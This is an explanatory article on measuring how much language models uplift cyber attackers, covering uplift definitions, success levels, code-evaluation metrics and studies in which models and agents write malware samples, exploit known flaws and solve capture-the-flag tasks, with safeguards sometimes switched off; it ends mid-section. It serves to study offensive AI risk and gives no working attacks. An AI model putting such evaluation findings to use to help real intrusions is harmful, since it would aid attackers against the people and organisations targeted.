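# Measuring how much language models help cyber attackers: direct prompting, feedback loops and real uplift

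## What uplift is, and three ways an attack attempt can count as a success

A large language model is a program that produces text, including code, in reply to a written request. A model that can find a fault in a company's software can help the company repair it, but it can also help an attacker use it to break in. Since 2022, researchers, AI companies and governments have tried to measure how much these models add to what an attacker can do.

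Large developers have a practical reason to measure uplift, because they have published frameworks that describe what they will do once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, finds two conditions that recur in these frameworks: a model significantly helps people with little security training carry out sophisticated attacks, or it can carry out a whole attack with no person involved. The frameworks do not agree on how much help is "significant". Whatever the threshold, nobody can tell whether a model meets the first condition by testing the model alone, because that condition depends on what people can do with its help.

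### A difference between two groups

The usual word for this help is uplift, meaning the difference between what a person achieves with a model and what the same kind of person achieves with ordinary tools and the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues define "harmful capability uplift" in nearly the same way in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. Search engines, manuals and ready-made attack programs existed before language models, so an attacker who would have succeeded with those gets no uplift from a model, however good its answers are.

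Measuring uplift therefore takes two groups of similar people, one with the model and one without. The research institute RAND ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the easiest of three attack exercises, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with a model than for novices without one. For technically trained participants, the gap was 5 points. Most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

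"The same kind of person" needs defining, because a model that greatly improves a beginner's chances may do nothing for a professional. Researchers commonly sort attackers into tiers. A novice has no security training, a technical attacker knows computing well and may have some security background, and an expert finds and exploits faults for a living. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes an older group of novices whose ability exceeded their skill, the "script kiddies" who ran attack tools written by other people and needed little understanding of them. Most company frameworks concentrate on attackers like these. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, they generally set no thresholds for expert, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

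"Uplift" is used in different ways, so a reader who finds it in a company's safety document should check what it refers to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several definitions. RAND has used the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, and AISI has used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI. In a 2024 document, OpenAI used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The 2026 paper also notes that "uplift" implies an improvement. The measured difference can still be zero or negative, because bad advice wastes time.

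A model's own score on a test isn't uplift, because there is no second group to compare it with. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. AISI, which ran the test, did not measure how much those models could help a human attacker. They might help a lot or a little, depending on who the attacker is and what that person could already do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give phishing as a case where a model's ability may not lead to a matching real-world effect. Models write convincing fraudulent emails, yet the counts of reported phishing that they examined showed no surge after ChatGPT appeared. They suspect that writing the email was never what held fraudsters back, though they allow that slow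 adoption could explain the same figures.

### The targets

Researchers cannot grade attacks on strangers' computers, so they build their own targets. The simplest is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security puzzle in which the solver must recover a hidden string, called the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Grading is easy because the submitted string either matches the flag or doesn't. A check that determines whether an attempt succeeded, such as this comparison or a software test, is called a verifier.

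CTFs are tidier than real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the instructions specify exactly what the model should look for, while a real attacker has a vaguer goal. It adds that the model's training data may have included published solutions.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a multi-step attack can run safely. AISI uses ranges that imitate real-world systems and gives the model a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as finding a protected piece of data. Ranges vary a good deal in how closely they resemble a real organisation. In May 2026 AISI described its two ranges at the time as small, undefended company networks on which the attacker already had a foothold.

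### Parsing, working, and reaching the objective

"The attack succeeded" can mean at least three things.

Syntactic validity means that generated code parses, compiles or assembles without error. Valid code can still fail at its task. For example, a script meant to copy one file may run without error but copy a different one.

Functional success means that the code, or a sequence of actions, does what it was meant to do in a test environment. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for models that carry out the stages of a security test, scores syntax and function separately on the same generated attack code. Averaged over nine models, 69% of the attempts ran without syntax errors and 26% had the intended effect. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so those levels are out of date, but the results still show that the two measures can rank models differently. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced valid syntax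 more often than Qwen-Max (72% against 65%), but its code worked less often (11% against 44%).

Operational success means that an attack reaches its objective against a real or realistic target, including its defences and defenders. Code that works on a test machine can fail here because security software blocks it or because someone on duty notices odd traffic and cuts the connection. In April 2026, AISI said it could not tell whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, would succeed against well-defended systems, because its test ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The hardened range of December 2026 ran automated protection on its machines but had no human or AI team responding to the intrusion, according to Help Net Security. Success on that range is more than functional success on an undefended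 network but less than full operational success.

For a single script, each level of success depends on the one before it. Code that does not parse cannot work, and code that fails on an undefended test machine is unlikely to work on a defended one. But a system that makes many attempts can write a dozen broken scripts before one that works, so a low rate of valid code does not rule out a successful attack.

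### An example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose a model writes 200 attack scripts, which researchers then check at each level.

| Level | Scripts that reach it | Share of all 200 | Share of the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic validity: parses | 180 | 90% | – |
| Functional success: does the intended thing on a test machine | 90 | 45% | 50% |
| Operational success: would reach its objective on a defended network | 9 | 4.5% | 10% |

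A headline could correctly report the model's success rate for the same 200 scripts as 90%, 45% or 4.5%, depending on what counts as success.

Suppose researchers in a separate study give people a security task, and 30% of those with the model finish it, compared with 24% of those with only the internet. The uplift is 6 percentage points, or 1.25 as a ratio (30 divided by 24).

Uplift can't be calculated from the script counts, because they have no comparison group. All 90 working scripts might duplicate programs that anyone can download, and so add nothing to what people can already do with the internet. Or 199 of the 200 scripts might be useless, while the remaining one gets novices past the single step where they always get stuck. The uplift would then be large despite the very low score, provided the novices could tell which script was the useful one. Uplift is also measured on people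 rather than scripts. People choose among a model's suggestions, repair them, misunderstand them and give up, and a count of scripts doesn't measure any of this.

A six-point gain doesn't show that the model wrote working code either, because it could also come from a clear explanation of an error message on a task that needed no script. In the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the opening questions of each exercise. They interpreted this as a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on, which a test of generated code doesn't measure.

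The ratio and the difference can also give quite different impressions of one result. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which they write as

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people alone),

because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks. That is convenient, but it hides the starting point. A rise from 2% to 8% is also 6 points, and its ratio is 4. A rise from 90% to 96% has a ratio of about 1.07.

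When nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. An infinite ratio does deserve attention, but a small trial can produce one by chance. If none of 20 unaided people finishes a task, their true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, with 95% confidence. Reporting both groups' raw success rates avoids most of this problem.

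They also recommend testing the model alone, in addition to people alone and people with the model. Without this third condition, researchers cannot tell whether a person collaborated with the model or merely passed on its answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model alone finishes the task 40% of the time. People with the model still have an uplift of 1.25 over people without it, but their 30% success rate is only 0.75 times that of the model alone.

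### One reply, a person in the loop, or an agent

The number also depends on how the model is used. In the simplest setup, direct prompting, the model receives one request and gives one reply. It gets no results from running its answer, so it has to get everything right on the first try.

In the next arrangement, a person runs what the model wrote, copies the error message back and asks for another version. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which the model receives the result of running its output and tries again. PentestGPT, an early assistant for security testers, worked this way. It proposed steps, and its user carried them out and reported what happened. *PentestEval* tests it in that form and also in a version where a program takes over the user's part. The benchmark also has a separate stage for repairs. Given the error message from a failed attempt, the nine models produced a successful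 correction 60% of the time on average, but the instruction asked only for code that ran without errors, which is easier to produce than a working attack.

An agent is a model connected to tools that chooses its own next action and reads the result, so no person has to relay commands and results. It runs inside software, called the scaffold, that gives it those tools, a memory and a format for acting. The person sets the goal and may do little else.

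People using the chatbots of 2025 almost never solved the harder RAND challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, which solved each of them in under an hour with simple instructions and minimal human oversight. The models were also newer, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using an agent. The result does bring an agent's score closer to a measure of uplift, because if anyone who can install a program can have it do the whole task, the score is some evidence of what a novice could achieve with it. The score doesn't show what that novice could have achieved alone, or how the novice would fare against a defender, with or without the agent.

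In this literature, "direct" can also describe a request that openly states a harmful purpose. This is separate from the mode of use, because a person can state or omit such a purpose both when asking a single question and when setting a goal for an agent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda complain that many tests rely on prompts that state criminal intent, which real attackers seldom do, so they built their own test from 100 ordinary technical questions.

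The distinction matters because models often refuse openly harmful requests, and a refusal is evidence of what a model will do rather than what it can do. *PentestEval* records refusals separately from failures for this reason, and AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its December test. The RAND trial left the safeguards on, and half of the participants who had a model met at least one refusal. The trial's results therefore measure the help participants got, which may be less than the models were able to give.

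## Judging generated attack code: from text similarity to observed behaviour, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 researchers usually judged generated attack code by measuring how closely its text resembled a reference, which was code that a person had written for the same English description. This took less work than running the code, the obvious way to find out whether it works. The models of that time wrote fragments of one or a few lines, which do little by themselves, and a test set contained hundreds of them.

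Most of the text-similarity measures came from machine translation. BLEU and ROUGE count the runs of consecutive words that two texts share (ROUGE-4 counts runs of four). Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, rescaled so that 1 means the texts are identical. Exact match gives 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise.

### Similarity to a reference

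Text similarity is an unreliable measure of whether generated code does what was asked. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a line meant to check whether a number is odd. Changing one character makes it check whether the number is even, yet the edit-distance score is still 0.94. Two correct ways of comparing a pair of strings score only 0.47 against each other because they are written differently.

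The study compared 23 automatic measures with human judgement. The researchers trained two translation models on descriptions and code from published exploits. The code was in either Python or assembly, a low-level language whose instructions correspond closely to the processor's operations. Several of the researchers independently read every fragment the models produced and marked it correct if it did what the description specified. They settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 53% of the assembly fragments and 59% of the Python fragments correct.

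The automatic scores for that same output ranged from 17% to 87% in assembly and from 5% to 91% in Python. A researcher could have reported almost any level of success just by choosing the measure.

A good measure should also be high for the particular fragments that people marked correct. Liguori and colleagues measured this with a correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Exact match tracked human judgement best in assembly, with r = 0.81 for one model and 0.78 for the other. Edit distance was best in Python, but with r = only 0.57 for both models. Assembly offers few ways to write a given operation, so 79% of the correct assembly fragments were identical to the reference. Only 43% of the correct Python fragments were identical, and exact match counted the rest as failures.

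ROUGE-4, a common metric in machine translation, never got above 0.23. The assembly fragments averaged about five words or symbols, and many were too short to contain the sequences of four that ROUGE-4 compares.

A metric can match the human average and still score individual fragments inaccurately. One version of ROUGE-2 gave the assembly output an average of 0.53, the same as the human figure, but its correlation with the human verdicts was only about 0.55. Correct fragments averaged 0.74 when they should have scored 1, and wrong ones averaged 0.28 when they should have scored 0, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

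The researchers also checked whether each fragment compiled, which is a test of syntactic validity. Every correct fragment compiled, but so did 72% of the wrong assembly fragments and 79% of the wrong Python ones. A fragment that fails to compile is therefore wrong, but compiling is only weak evidence that a fragment is correct. Of all the assembly fragments from these models, 53% were correct, compared with about 61% of those that compiled.

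All of this concerns fragments of code, so even a perfect measure of whether five symbols match their description would not show that a model can write a whole attack. These models could not have written one from a single general request. The study also left out public systems such as ChatGPT because their rules restrict malicious use. It assumed an attacker or defender who builds a code generator privately.

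### Comparing what the code does

Human judgement is slow, and reviewers make mistakes when they are tired. The usual careful procedure for assembly was to test whether the code was valid with an assembler, the program that turns assembly into machine instructions, and have people decide whether it did the right thing. Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts*, used three human evaluators (two doctoral students and a researcher with a doctorate) who knew assembly and security. They reviewed the fragments separately, then resolved their discrepancies until they reached 100% agreement. That figure doesn't show how often they agreed at first, which would better indicate how hard the judgements were.

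The study aimed to automate the human part of the evaluation. Its method, ACCA, first compares the generated fragment with the reference and accepts it if the two are identical. If they differ, ACCA builds a small complete program around each and runs the assembler. Generated code that does not assemble counts as wrong. Otherwise, ACCA compares what the two programs do.

For this last step, ACCA uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of actual numbers. Suppose one program doubles its input by multiplying it by two and another by adding the input to itself. Given the symbol x, both produce 2x, so a single comparison covers every possible input. ACCA compares the whole state of the simulated processor this way, including its stored values, status flags and the conditions that lead to each possible ending. If every ending of one program matches an ending of the other,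 ACCA counts the generated code as correct.

The researchers tested ACCA on five models, using 590 descriptions for each. Its results matched the human evaluators' verdicts for about 93% of the code fragments. The researchers also calculated how closely the older measures, and ChatGPT as a judge, correlated with human judgement.

| How the fragment was judged | Average correlation with human verdicts |
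|---|---|
| ACCA | 0.84 |
| Edit distance | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT, given the reference | 0.64 |
| Exact match | 0.59 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.56 |
| Assembler check | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT, given the English description | 0.34 |

Exact match was the best measure for assembly in the 2022 study, but here edit distance did better for the same language. The models and examples had changed between the studies, so a measure that performs well in one may not do so in another. The ChatGPT results come from GPT-3.5 and are weak evidence of how well a newer model would judge code.

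ACCA was stricter than the human reviewers, accepting 65% of the fragments compared with their 71%. In about 99% of the disagreements, it rejected a fragment that they had accepted. Some of these rejections were plainly wrong. If a description asks for a zero to be stored but does not say which register to use, the reference and the model's code may use different ones. Both are correct, but they leave the processor in different states. In other cases the reviewers had overlooked a side effect, such as a changed status flag, so human judgement is also an imperfect standard.

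The method suits short code. The number of possible final states can grow exponentially with the number of branches. ACCA stops after 100 steps and counts anything unfinished as wrong. This limit affected only 16 of the 2,950 fragments, but the longest examples in the collection had only 18 instructions. A script that reads files and waits for replies from a network would be much harder to reduce to a list of final states. ACCA also needs a reference, so it can only mark code as correct if it does the same thing as an existing example.

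### Validity depends on the procedure

Whether generated code parses depends on what researchers do to the model's reply before they check it. For example, an assembler will reject a fragment that refers to a label defined elsewhere in the program. ACCA adds a placeholder for the missing label and tries again, so it accepts fragments that a plain assembler check would fail.

The effect can be much larger. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) set out to check whether the isolated computers used to run untrusted code are in fact isolated. They listed 51 actions that such a computer might need to block and asked three versions of CodeLlama-7B, a small code-writing model, to write a test for each action, with ten attempts per version. On average, 16.47% of the replies were valid code. Many replies contained explanations alongside the code or instead of it, and when the researchers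 removed this text from the same replies, the valid share rose to 40.13%.

The cleaning also cut the Python-specialised version's lead over the three-model average from about 11 percentage points (27.8% against 16.47%) to about 5 (45.0% against 40.13%). Some of its original lead had come from leaving out the commentary rather than from writing better Python.

Which figure is more useful depends on whether a person or a program receives the reply. *Malla* (2024) investigates criminal services whose sellers take a public or uncensored model, wrap it in an application and charge for access. Customers use them through a graphical window or a programming interface to write malicious code and phishing emails, among other things. Someone reading a reply in a window can easily delete a stray sentence, but a program that passes the reply straight to an interpreter will fail on it unless its author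 has added a cleaning step. An evaluation of such a service therefore needs to separate badly formatted replies from bad code.

Even after cleaning, most of the valid CodeLlama programs could not run without changes, because they lacked the libraries they needed or contained dummy values. Rabin and colleagues continued with tests they had written by hand. Together, the three versions had produced at least one valid program for each of the 51 actions. This full coverage and the 40% rate per reply describe the same output, and neither measures how many programs worked.

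Model settings also affect the parse rate. Rabin and colleagues limited each reply to 400 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Such a limit can cut a program off partway, making it invalid even if the full version would have parsed. Software can also force a model to produce valid grammar, in which case a parse rate near 100% reflects the software.

The wording of a request also affects the quality of the generated code. Improta, Liguori and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation*, reworded the English descriptions in a test set of assembly code while keeping their meaning. Substituting words reduced the syntactic correctness of three models' code by about 10% on average and its semantic correctness (whether it did what was asked) by about 20%. Leaving words out reduced them by about 18% and 34%. In both cases,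 checking only whether the code parsed would have missed much of the decline.

These descriptions imitated how descriptions normally vary between competent developers, so a test set with one careful description per task probably overstates how well a model performs for real users. Including varied descriptions in the training data recovered part of the lost performance, which suggests that the models had partly learned the style of the descriptions.

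### Recording behaviour in a sandbox

By 2026 models could write whole scripts, and researchers could compare what those scripts did on a real operating system. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) studied code in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows. They collected 817 malicious scripts and 1,127 one-line commands and paired each with an English description. They trained four small open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on most of the pairs and tested them on 236 others.

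The first of the evaluation's three stages measured similarity to the original script, using measures that suit code better than plain BLEU. The second measured code quality and included a parse check, which 79% to 93% of the scripts passed, depending on the model. For three of the models, most failures were unfinished blocks or misplaced symbols, which the researchers attribute to output that ended too soon.

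The other half of the quality stage used a standard code checker. It gave no warnings or other remarks on 44.0% of the best model's scripts, compared with 38.9% of the real malicious scripts. Since the real scripts scored lower, this half measures tidiness and is weak evidence of whether an attack would work.

In the third stage, the researchers ran both the original and the generated script in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that they reset to the same state before each run. They recorded what happened and checked it against detection rules, patterns that security teams use to spot suspicious activity. They then compared which rules each script had triggered.

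Their main measure was the Jaccard index, the number of rules on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

J = |G ∩ T| / |G ∪ T|,

where G is the set of rules that the generated script triggered and T the set that the original triggered. Suppose the original triggers rules A, B and C, and the generated script triggers B, C and D. They share two rules out of four, so J is 2/4, or 50%. Identical lists give 100%, and lists with nothing in common give 0%.

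On the 212 test samples whose originals triggered at least one rule, the best of the four models had a median Jaccard index of 84.5%, and the lists were identical in 48.4% of cases. For the other three models, the share of identical lists ranged from 30.8% to 46.6%.

A comparison of full-size and compressed models shows why the third stage was useful, since parse rates alone would have misidentified which model compression harmed more. Attackers with modest hardware might compress a model to reduce the memory it needs. Compression left the best model's parse rate essentially unchanged, but its share of identical lists fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. For another model, Yi-Coder, the parse rate fell from 84.7% to 68.6%, while the share of identical lists barely moved, from 41.3% to 40.2%.

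The headline figures warrant caution. Judging by the researchers' sampling, nearly half of the 236 test samples were one-line commands, and the published overlap figure combines them with full scripts. A short command may trigger only one or two rules, which makes it easier for the generated version to trigger the same list as the original. The models may also have already seen some of the originals. Pianese and colleagues consider this risk negligible because they removed the scripts' disguises and wrote new descriptions. But only about a quarter of the collected scripts were disguised, and the one-line commands came from public sources.

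The descriptions also contributed a good deal to the results. Each one summarised the script, listed its operations step by step and named the parts of Windows involved. Someone who can write such a description already knows most of what the script has to do. The study shows that small models can turn a detailed plan into code, but it does not show whether they can help a novice who has no plan.

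Matching recorded events is also far from success in a real attack. The researchers switched off the computer's security mechanisms, assumed that the attacker could already run code on it, and installed the tools that some scripts needed. A simulated network answered the scripts' requests. The researchers say they were not testing whether the code could evade a live defence.

The index counts detection rules, so a generated script with a perfect match sets off the same alarms as the original, and those alarms could cause it to fail on a defended network. Some rules respond to an attempt, so triggering one doesn't prove that the action behind it succeeded. A script that achieved the same result while triggering fewer rules would lose points. The index is good evidence that generated and real code behave alike in the sandbox, which was its purpose.

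### First attempts by models from 2026

The PowerShell study used models small enough for the researchers to train themselves. *ORCAGen* (Ahmed, Sajid and colleagues, 2026) reports results for larger commercial models on a related, mainly defensive task. Its system generates code that deceives a malicious program, for example with fake files or decoy passwords, so that defenders can watch the program without losing anything real. To test the deception, the ORCAGen team also had the models write limited samples that each imitated a single malicious behaviour.

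The study used 15 scenarios, five each for keyloggers, information stealers and ransomware. A test sample succeeded if it compiled, ran and showed the expected behaviour. The defensive code had to compile, run and interfere with that behaviour. Neither test compared the code with a reference program, so a model could succeed with any approach that worked. The table gives the number of scenarios in which each model's code worked at the first attempt, without corrections.

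| Model | Defensive code | Test samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 15 | declined |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 4 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The two columns rank the models differently. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched GPT-5.5 on the test samples but was well behind it on the defensive code. A single "first-attempt success rate" for the study would hide this difference, and quoting the 100% as a rate for attack code would be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write the test samples, so the researchers evaluated its defensive code against samples from GPT-5.5.

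Because there are only fifteen scenarios, a model that succeeds in all of them could still have a true success rate as low as about 82%, with 95% confidence. The misses also vary in seriousness. GPT-5.5's single miss needed one small compatibility fix, whereas some of Qwen3-Coder's errors involved functions or data that did not exist. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are no longer their developers' newest models, so newer ones may do better.

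The test samples ran on an isolated virtual computer with Windows 7, which lacks some of the protections in later versions. They worked only on dummy files, and nothing could leave the machine. Their success therefore shows only that they work in an easy setting. Ahmed and colleagues also ran the defensive code against 150 real malicious programs, and it completely disrupted or misdirected 144 of them. The study contains no equivalent trial of the generated samples against a defended computer, so it provides more extensive evidence on defence than on attack.

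Even at the first attempt, the models received much more than a bare request. The system looked up relevant entries in a collection of notes on malicious behaviours and defences, and supplied them together with examples and a partly written project. GPT-5.5 scored 15 out of 15 with this help, and Ahmed and colleagues measured how much the help mattered by taking it away. With a plain request for the defensive code, the model succeeded in none of the 15 scenarios at the first attempt, and in 7 after five rounds of corrections. With only the notes added, it reached 11 after two rounds and then stopped improving.

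## What a single request or a hint can show: direct prompting, 2023 to 2025

A test score depends on the prompt as well as the model, as GPT-5.5's results with and without supporting material showed, so it helps to know what evaluators put in the prompt. They may include facts about the target, such as which flaw its software has, or advice on strategy, such as what kind of weakness to look for. They may also state a purpose, which affects whether the model agrees to help at all.

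Almost all the scores in this section come from models released by 2025 and are too old to describe current systems. By the end of 2026, newer systems had solved the RAND challenges and broken into AISI's hardened range. Developers have also begun to test models without some of the information that earlier tests supplied. *CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on real web flaws without giving it their descriptions or the source code. The old experiments still show how much a prompt can change a result.

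### Scoring one reply

Direct prompting tests what a model can produce from its knowledge and reasoning alone. One reply can be enough to decode a message included in the prompt, but if the task requires looking around a website, a model that can only return text has to guess what is there.

A wrong reply scores zero whether the model lacked the knowledge, guessed a file name incorrectly, made a mistake that an error message would have revealed, or declined to help. A right answer is more informative, because a hidden flag is nearly impossible to guess.

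Amazon used this kind of scoring in 2025, when it checked whether its Nova Premier model was safe to release. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40 public CTFs. Each came with a program file, a recording of network traffic or a web address, and the model had to produce the flag. The score was the fraction of tasks "solved in a single response". Nova Premier answered more security questions correctly than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but showed no consistent improvement on the CTFs. The researchers concluded that knowing more had not made it better at carrying out real attacks.

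Forty puzzles are limited evidence for that conclusion, particularly since it isn't clear what counted as a single response. In the published records of individual tasks, Nova Premier issues commands. In the simplest task, it unpacked a program, ran it and read out the flag, which a model that could only write text couldn't have done. "A single response" may therefore mean one whole run that ends in one submitted answer. A score from such a run isn't comparable with one from a test that allows only a written reply.

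In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 40 CTFs in a guided mode, which divides a task into intermediate questions. They found a 7.5% "uplift", meaning here a gain over an earlier Nova model. If the figure is in percentage points, that is three more tasks. The evaluators supplied part of the strategy through the intermediate questions, which show the solver what to find out next. The researchers noted that Nova 2.0 Lite depended on structured guidance in one of the tasks it solved.

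### Facts about the target

When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker usually releases a fix, and a public database called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists the flaw with a short description. Attackers can read the description too, and can attack systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. A flaw that is publicly known but still unfixed on some systems is called a one-day vulnerability. A zero-day test withholds the description, so the attacker has to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

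Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rebuilt 15 real flaws on isolated systems and had an agent attack each one five times. When given the published description of each flaw, the agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once in five runs, compared with one (7%) without the description. With the description, 40% of individual runs succeeded on average, so the 87% depends on having several tries.

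The sample is only fifteen flaws, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate run from about 60% to 98% with the description and from almost zero to about 32% without it. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, because the agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended.

It is less clear how the description helped. Without it, the agent still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but exploited only one of those five. If the description had only told the agent which flaw to attack, the agent should have been able to exploit most of the flaws it found by itself. The description may also have helped it carry out the attack, or the search for the flaw may have left too little room for the attack. The agent took about as many actions without the description as with it (21 against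 24 on average), though it had more to do. Fang and colleagues suspect this was partly because the model could hold only a limited amount of text at once.

The choice of flaws probably made the descriptions look more useful than they usually are. Fang and colleagues left out flaws they could not reproduce, sometimes because the published description was too vague. The agent could also search the web, so a description may have helped it find further material about the same flaw. The researchers withheld the prompt for ethical reasons, so all this is hard for outsiders to check.

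A larger test by some of the same researchers found a much smaller effect. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 40 web flaws rated critical, with and without the descriptions. According to *CyberEvolver*, the best agents exploited 12.5% with a description and 10% without one, a difference of one flaw.

The tests differ in ways that could account for some of this. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents a list of eight possible goals, such as reading a protected database, and accepted any of them as a success, so even the agents without a description knew what kinds of damage to aim for. The flaws may also have been harder to exploit once found. *CyberEvolver* reports that later auditors identified validity problems in the original version of the benchmark, so a difference of one flaw is weak evidence. Still, the drop from 87% to 7% comes from one agent and 15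 flaws, which is too narrow a basis for a general measure of how much a description helps.

It wasn't a fixed limit on GPT-4 either. *xOffense* (2025) summarises a follow-up study in which a team of GPT-4 agents, given no descriptions of the flaws, exploited up to 42% of 14 real flaws in at least one of five tries, and 18% in a single try. The flaws differed from those in the earlier study, so the follow-up can't show how much the teamwork added.

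A description of a flaw only helps a model that can act on it. GPT-3.5 and the eight open models that Fang and colleagues tested were given descriptions and still exploited none of the 15 flaws.

In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) connected GPT-4o to Bandit, a game that teaches beginners to use a Linux computer by having them find a password on each level. Of the 25 levels that worked with their program, the model solved 18 (72%) without help and two more (80% in total) after a hint gave it a fact that any human player would have.

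Both hints gave the number in the right file's name. A human player could have worked it out from the level number, but the program hadn't told GPT-4o which level it was on. The extra eight points therefore came from supplying information the prompt had left out, and are weak evidence that the model needed an expert. Extra help made no difference on two of the levels it never solved.

The choice of levels affects the result more than the hints do. Bandit has 33 levels, and most of those left out needed several commands in one continuous session, which the connecting program couldn't provide. Counting all 33 would lower the 80% to 61%, though the lower figure would partly reflect the program's limits.

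### Advice on where to look

Happe, Kaplan and Cito studied advice directly in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which they extended until 2025. They built 12 virtual Linux machines with one weakness each. The model started with an ordinary user's account and had to gain administrator powers within 60 steps. In some runs, the prompt included a one-sentence hint meant to imitate an item on professional testers' checklists.

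The table shows how many of the 12 machines each system solved. The percentages are rounded down, as in the study.

| System | Without a hint | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a record of its commands | 4 (33%) | 8 (66%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a running summary | 8 (66%) | 10 (83%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a record of its commands | 2 (16%) | 6 (50%) |
| Llama 3 70B, with a record of its commands | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) |
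| Llama 3 8B, with a record of its commands | 0 (0%) | 2 (16%) |
| Human professional | 9 (75%) | 11 (91%) |

GPT-4-Turbo went from four machines (33%) to eight (66%) when it received hints. It made the same gain without hints when it kept a summary of what it had learned instead of the raw record. Adding hints to the version with the summary raised the result from 66% to 83%. The two rises from 33% to 66% are easy to confuse, so anyone who quotes a figure for hints from this study needs to say which version it started from.

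With only 12 machines, one more success adds about eight percentage points. But the four machines on which GPT-4-Turbo with the raw record succeeded only with hints all had an administrator's password that was weak, reused or stored in a file. The human professional, who had seven years' experience and about five minutes per machine, also needed hints for the weak and the reused password. The professional's higher score with hints comes from a second try at the failed machines, so some of that gain could be due to practice.

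A success rate also doesn't show how much faster the model succeeds with hints. On the machine with the password in a file, GPT-4-Turbo with the summary succeeded at step 54 without a hint and at step 3 with one. If the researchers had stopped every run after 20 steps, this version would have solved five machines without hints and eight with them, a gain of three, compared with a gain of two over the full 60 steps.

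Happe and colleagues describe their hints as pointing to a class of weakness, and eight of the 11 they list only suggest that a certain kind of mistake might be present. The other three give information about the target. One is that the user has access to a particular program, and the other two identify a file or folder that the system processes automatically. These three hints can't explain the four extra machines, because GPT-4-Turbo with the raw record had already solved one of the three machines without a hint and failed on the other two with or without one.

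General background articles did not help in the same way. When the researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo a long selection of articles on techniques relevant to the 12 machines, it solved five. With the same enlarged memory but no articles, it solved seven within 60 steps. The researchers concluded that the articles added nothing useful to what the model already knew. An earlier study by Fang's group found that removing background documents roughly halved an agent's success against websites. The group didn't publish those documents, so readers can't tell whether they were better chosen or closer to the answers.

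Models also do not always use the information they find. GPT-3.5-Turbo repeatedly displayed a file containing the administrator's password and even searched the file for the password, but never tried to log in with it.

In Fang's study, the Linux machine tests and Bandit, the agents could run commands and read the output whether or not they had the extra information. The comparisons therefore isolate the effect of information, but don't show how a model would do with a hint and no way to try anything out. Bandit allows a rough estimate of that. GPT-4o needed only one command on 12 of the 25 levels, so it would have scored about 48% if it had been limited to one reply and somebody had run the command. The other levels it solved required output from at least one earlier command.

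### The stated purpose, and refusals

A prompt that states a harmful purpose can lower a score without making the task any harder, because a refusal counts as a failure. Evaluators need two numbers to tell refusal from inability:

share of tasks solved = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed.

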